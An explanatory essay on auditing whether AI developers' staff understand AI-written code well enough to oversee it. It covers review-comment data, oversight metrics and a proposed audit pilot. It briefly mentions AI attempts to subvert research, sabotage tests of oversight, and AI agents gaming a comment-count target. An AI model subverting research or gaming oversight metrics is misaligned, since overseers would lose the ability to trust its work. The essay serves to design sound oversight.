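The gap appeared in three of the four types of question. The fourth type, which is probably closest to what oversight requires, asked how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of code. A test can therefore detect a real loss of knowledge that matters little for catching errors. Both experiments also used older AI systems and tasks lasting under an hour, whereas a research team may work on the same code for months.

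Surveys suggest that professionals have similar problems. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI, though finding and fixing bugs felt practically unchanged. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that knowingly put off understanding code because it worked. One participant then gave the bugs back to the AI to fix.

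### What falling review comments suggest

Experiments test understanding directly but cover few people, while company records cover everyone. But these records show people using what they know rather than learning anything new, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues about skills in general. The largest set of records on AI research has the same limit.

Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each accepted change, they checked whether a person other than its author had reviewed it and how many comments reviewers left on the code. Comments are a reasonable proxy for attention, because reviewers say that understanding a change is the hardest part of their job, and earlier research links participation in review to fewer defects.

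| Changes accepted | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People were about as likely as before to review a change from an ordinary contributor, but they left less than half as many comments per line. The lower review rate for AI-written changes disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes. The sharp fall for high-volume accounts also shrinks among projects that were active throughout.

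Comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600. Comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Reviewers may be spreading similar attention over more code, which would be worrying, but the line counts also include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read closely.

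Fewer comments could also mean that the code was cleaner or that an AI reviewer had already caught the obvious mistakes. A reviewer can understand a change and say nothing, or comment on one they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither steady nor falling figures prove whether comprehension is good or bad. Public projects may also differ from frontier developers' private work, and no frontier developer has published comparable figures.

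### Which oversight metrics help

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, six of which track either how much oversight a company could perform or how much it performs. The table includes a seventh, on subversion, because that metric also lags behind events.

| Metric | What it can reveal | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight using deliberate sabotage | Whether the company's checks would catch it | Before a real incident |
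| Staff views on AI | Whether staff find AI useful for oversight | At each survey |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How people oversaw the AI's contribution | At each decision |
| Researchers' use of time | Hours spent reviewing AI's work | Continuously |
| Number and performance of researchers | How many people could do the checking | At each staff count |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | What reviewers missed | After someone finds the defect |
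| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight the company needs | After someone detects the attempt |

The defect count is a flawed measure of understanding because it might improve if staff stopped understanding the code and so found fewer defects. The sabotage tests avoid this problem because the testers know what they planted. But the tests Chan and colleagues describe cover a company's whole oversight system, so monitoring software could catch every attempt while the staff noticed nothing. To assess staff understanding, a regulator would have to record separately what people caught without the software.

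OpenAI and Anthropic already report how often people intervene in agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues call this the closest published proxy for understanding, but a person may intervene simply because a program crashed. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly warns against counting AI use, because someone can delegate heavily and still check and understand the result, and a single obscure but critical component can put a team at serious risk.

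### How a target could be gamed

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, applies to AI oversight the old warning that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made its cars run differently during them. Similarly, if a regulator rewarded the number of review comments, a developer's AI agents could produce thousands overnight.

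A team could also cram for an oral examination. Short notice helps to prevent this, since a team that cannot predict which work auditors will choose has to be ready to explain all of it. Checking records from the time of approval will help less as agents write more of them, because a thorough design document may not show that the team understood the work.

Follow-up questions are the main defence against rehearsed answers, and the auditors in the invented audit identified the failing team by asking one. A fixed list of questions would soon circulate among staff, so auditors need to know enough to ask questions they hadn't planned.

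The ban on AI-written answers will need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants barred from using AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers stopped seeing the problem only after moving to a platform that let them record participants' screens. These paid volunteers had little at stake, whereas a failed audit could delay a model. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) finds evidence that supervised programming contests without AI can distinguish people who have learned from those who let AI replace their practice, even when their ordinary output looks the same.

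A developer may also try to keep difficult work off the list from which auditors draw their samples. Auditors would find large hidden projects through records of computing power, but they could still miss small experiments that shape later decisions.

*Epistemological Debt* (2026) suggests testing people earlier, before they use AI on a defined piece of work. The person responsible would have to devise and defend a change without AI. Cramming for the test would do no harm, because the person would know the system before the agents began. But the test would be slow, and the knowledge could go out of date as agents changed the code.

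Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several measures, employing evaluators with different incentives and letting each measure expire unless someone shows that it still works. To test an examination of human understanding, a regulator could compare teams' grades with the share of planted faults that the same teams catch. If teams that passed caught no more faults than teams that failed, the examination should expire.

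### What a pilot could establish

Bodkin and colleagues propose to fix the criteria for their trial of 22 audits in advance. Two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes. They should agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each topic, and at least 90% of the time on whether a topic contains minor gaps. In at least 90% of cases, preparation should fit the time allowed and the meeting should take place by its deadline. The trial would also record how often auditors find gaps and, if they find enough, test whether signals such as a fall in comments predict them.

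The 90% standard for agreement on ratings is weaker than it looks. Suppose each auditor passes 95% of topics, but picks the failures at random. The chance that both pass a topic, or both fail it, is:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Two auditors with no ability to judge understanding would therefore agree about 90.5% of the time. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

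Kappa would be zero here. A pilot should report kappa alongside the raw percentage agreement, or include enough weak teams that auditors cannot agree merely by passing everyone.

Two auditors can also agree and both be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot finds few gaps, it cannot show whether the staff understand their work or the test is too weak. A developer could help settle this by having the auditors also examine some people who had never worked on the project and had only read an AI's summary of it. If the auditors did not know who had worked on the project and passed these people as often as the real team, the examination would not be measuring understanding.

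### What a regulator would need

Under Bodkin and colleagues' design, teams and managers can appeal a grade, but they have no reason to challenge a lenient pass. To contest such a pass, a regulator would first need the legal right to reopen it or, better, to send its own examiner to the original meeting.

Bodkin and colleagues give no staffing figures for a regulator, but their pilot allows a rough estimate. Two auditors would complete two audits a week, or about 40 hours of expert time per audit. If ten developers each held 22 examinations a quarter and the regulator duplicated a tenth of them, it would need about 880 hours a quarter, or fewer than two full-time staff.

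Learning how each company works would take longer. The pilot allows two weeks per company for this, so preparing two examiners for all ten developers would take another 1,600 hours at the start. The examiners would also need to update their knowledge as the systems changed. A regulator would probably do better to assign examiners to particular companies and rotate them occasionally. Each examiner would need enough expertise to question a frontier researcher without relying on the company's explanation.

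Those examiners would need the code as it stood when staff approved it, the experimental results, the recording of the examination, and the transcripts of what staff had asked their agents at the time. Without the transcripts, they would often be unable to tell whether a researcher had understood a change before approving it or had learned about it the night before the meeting.
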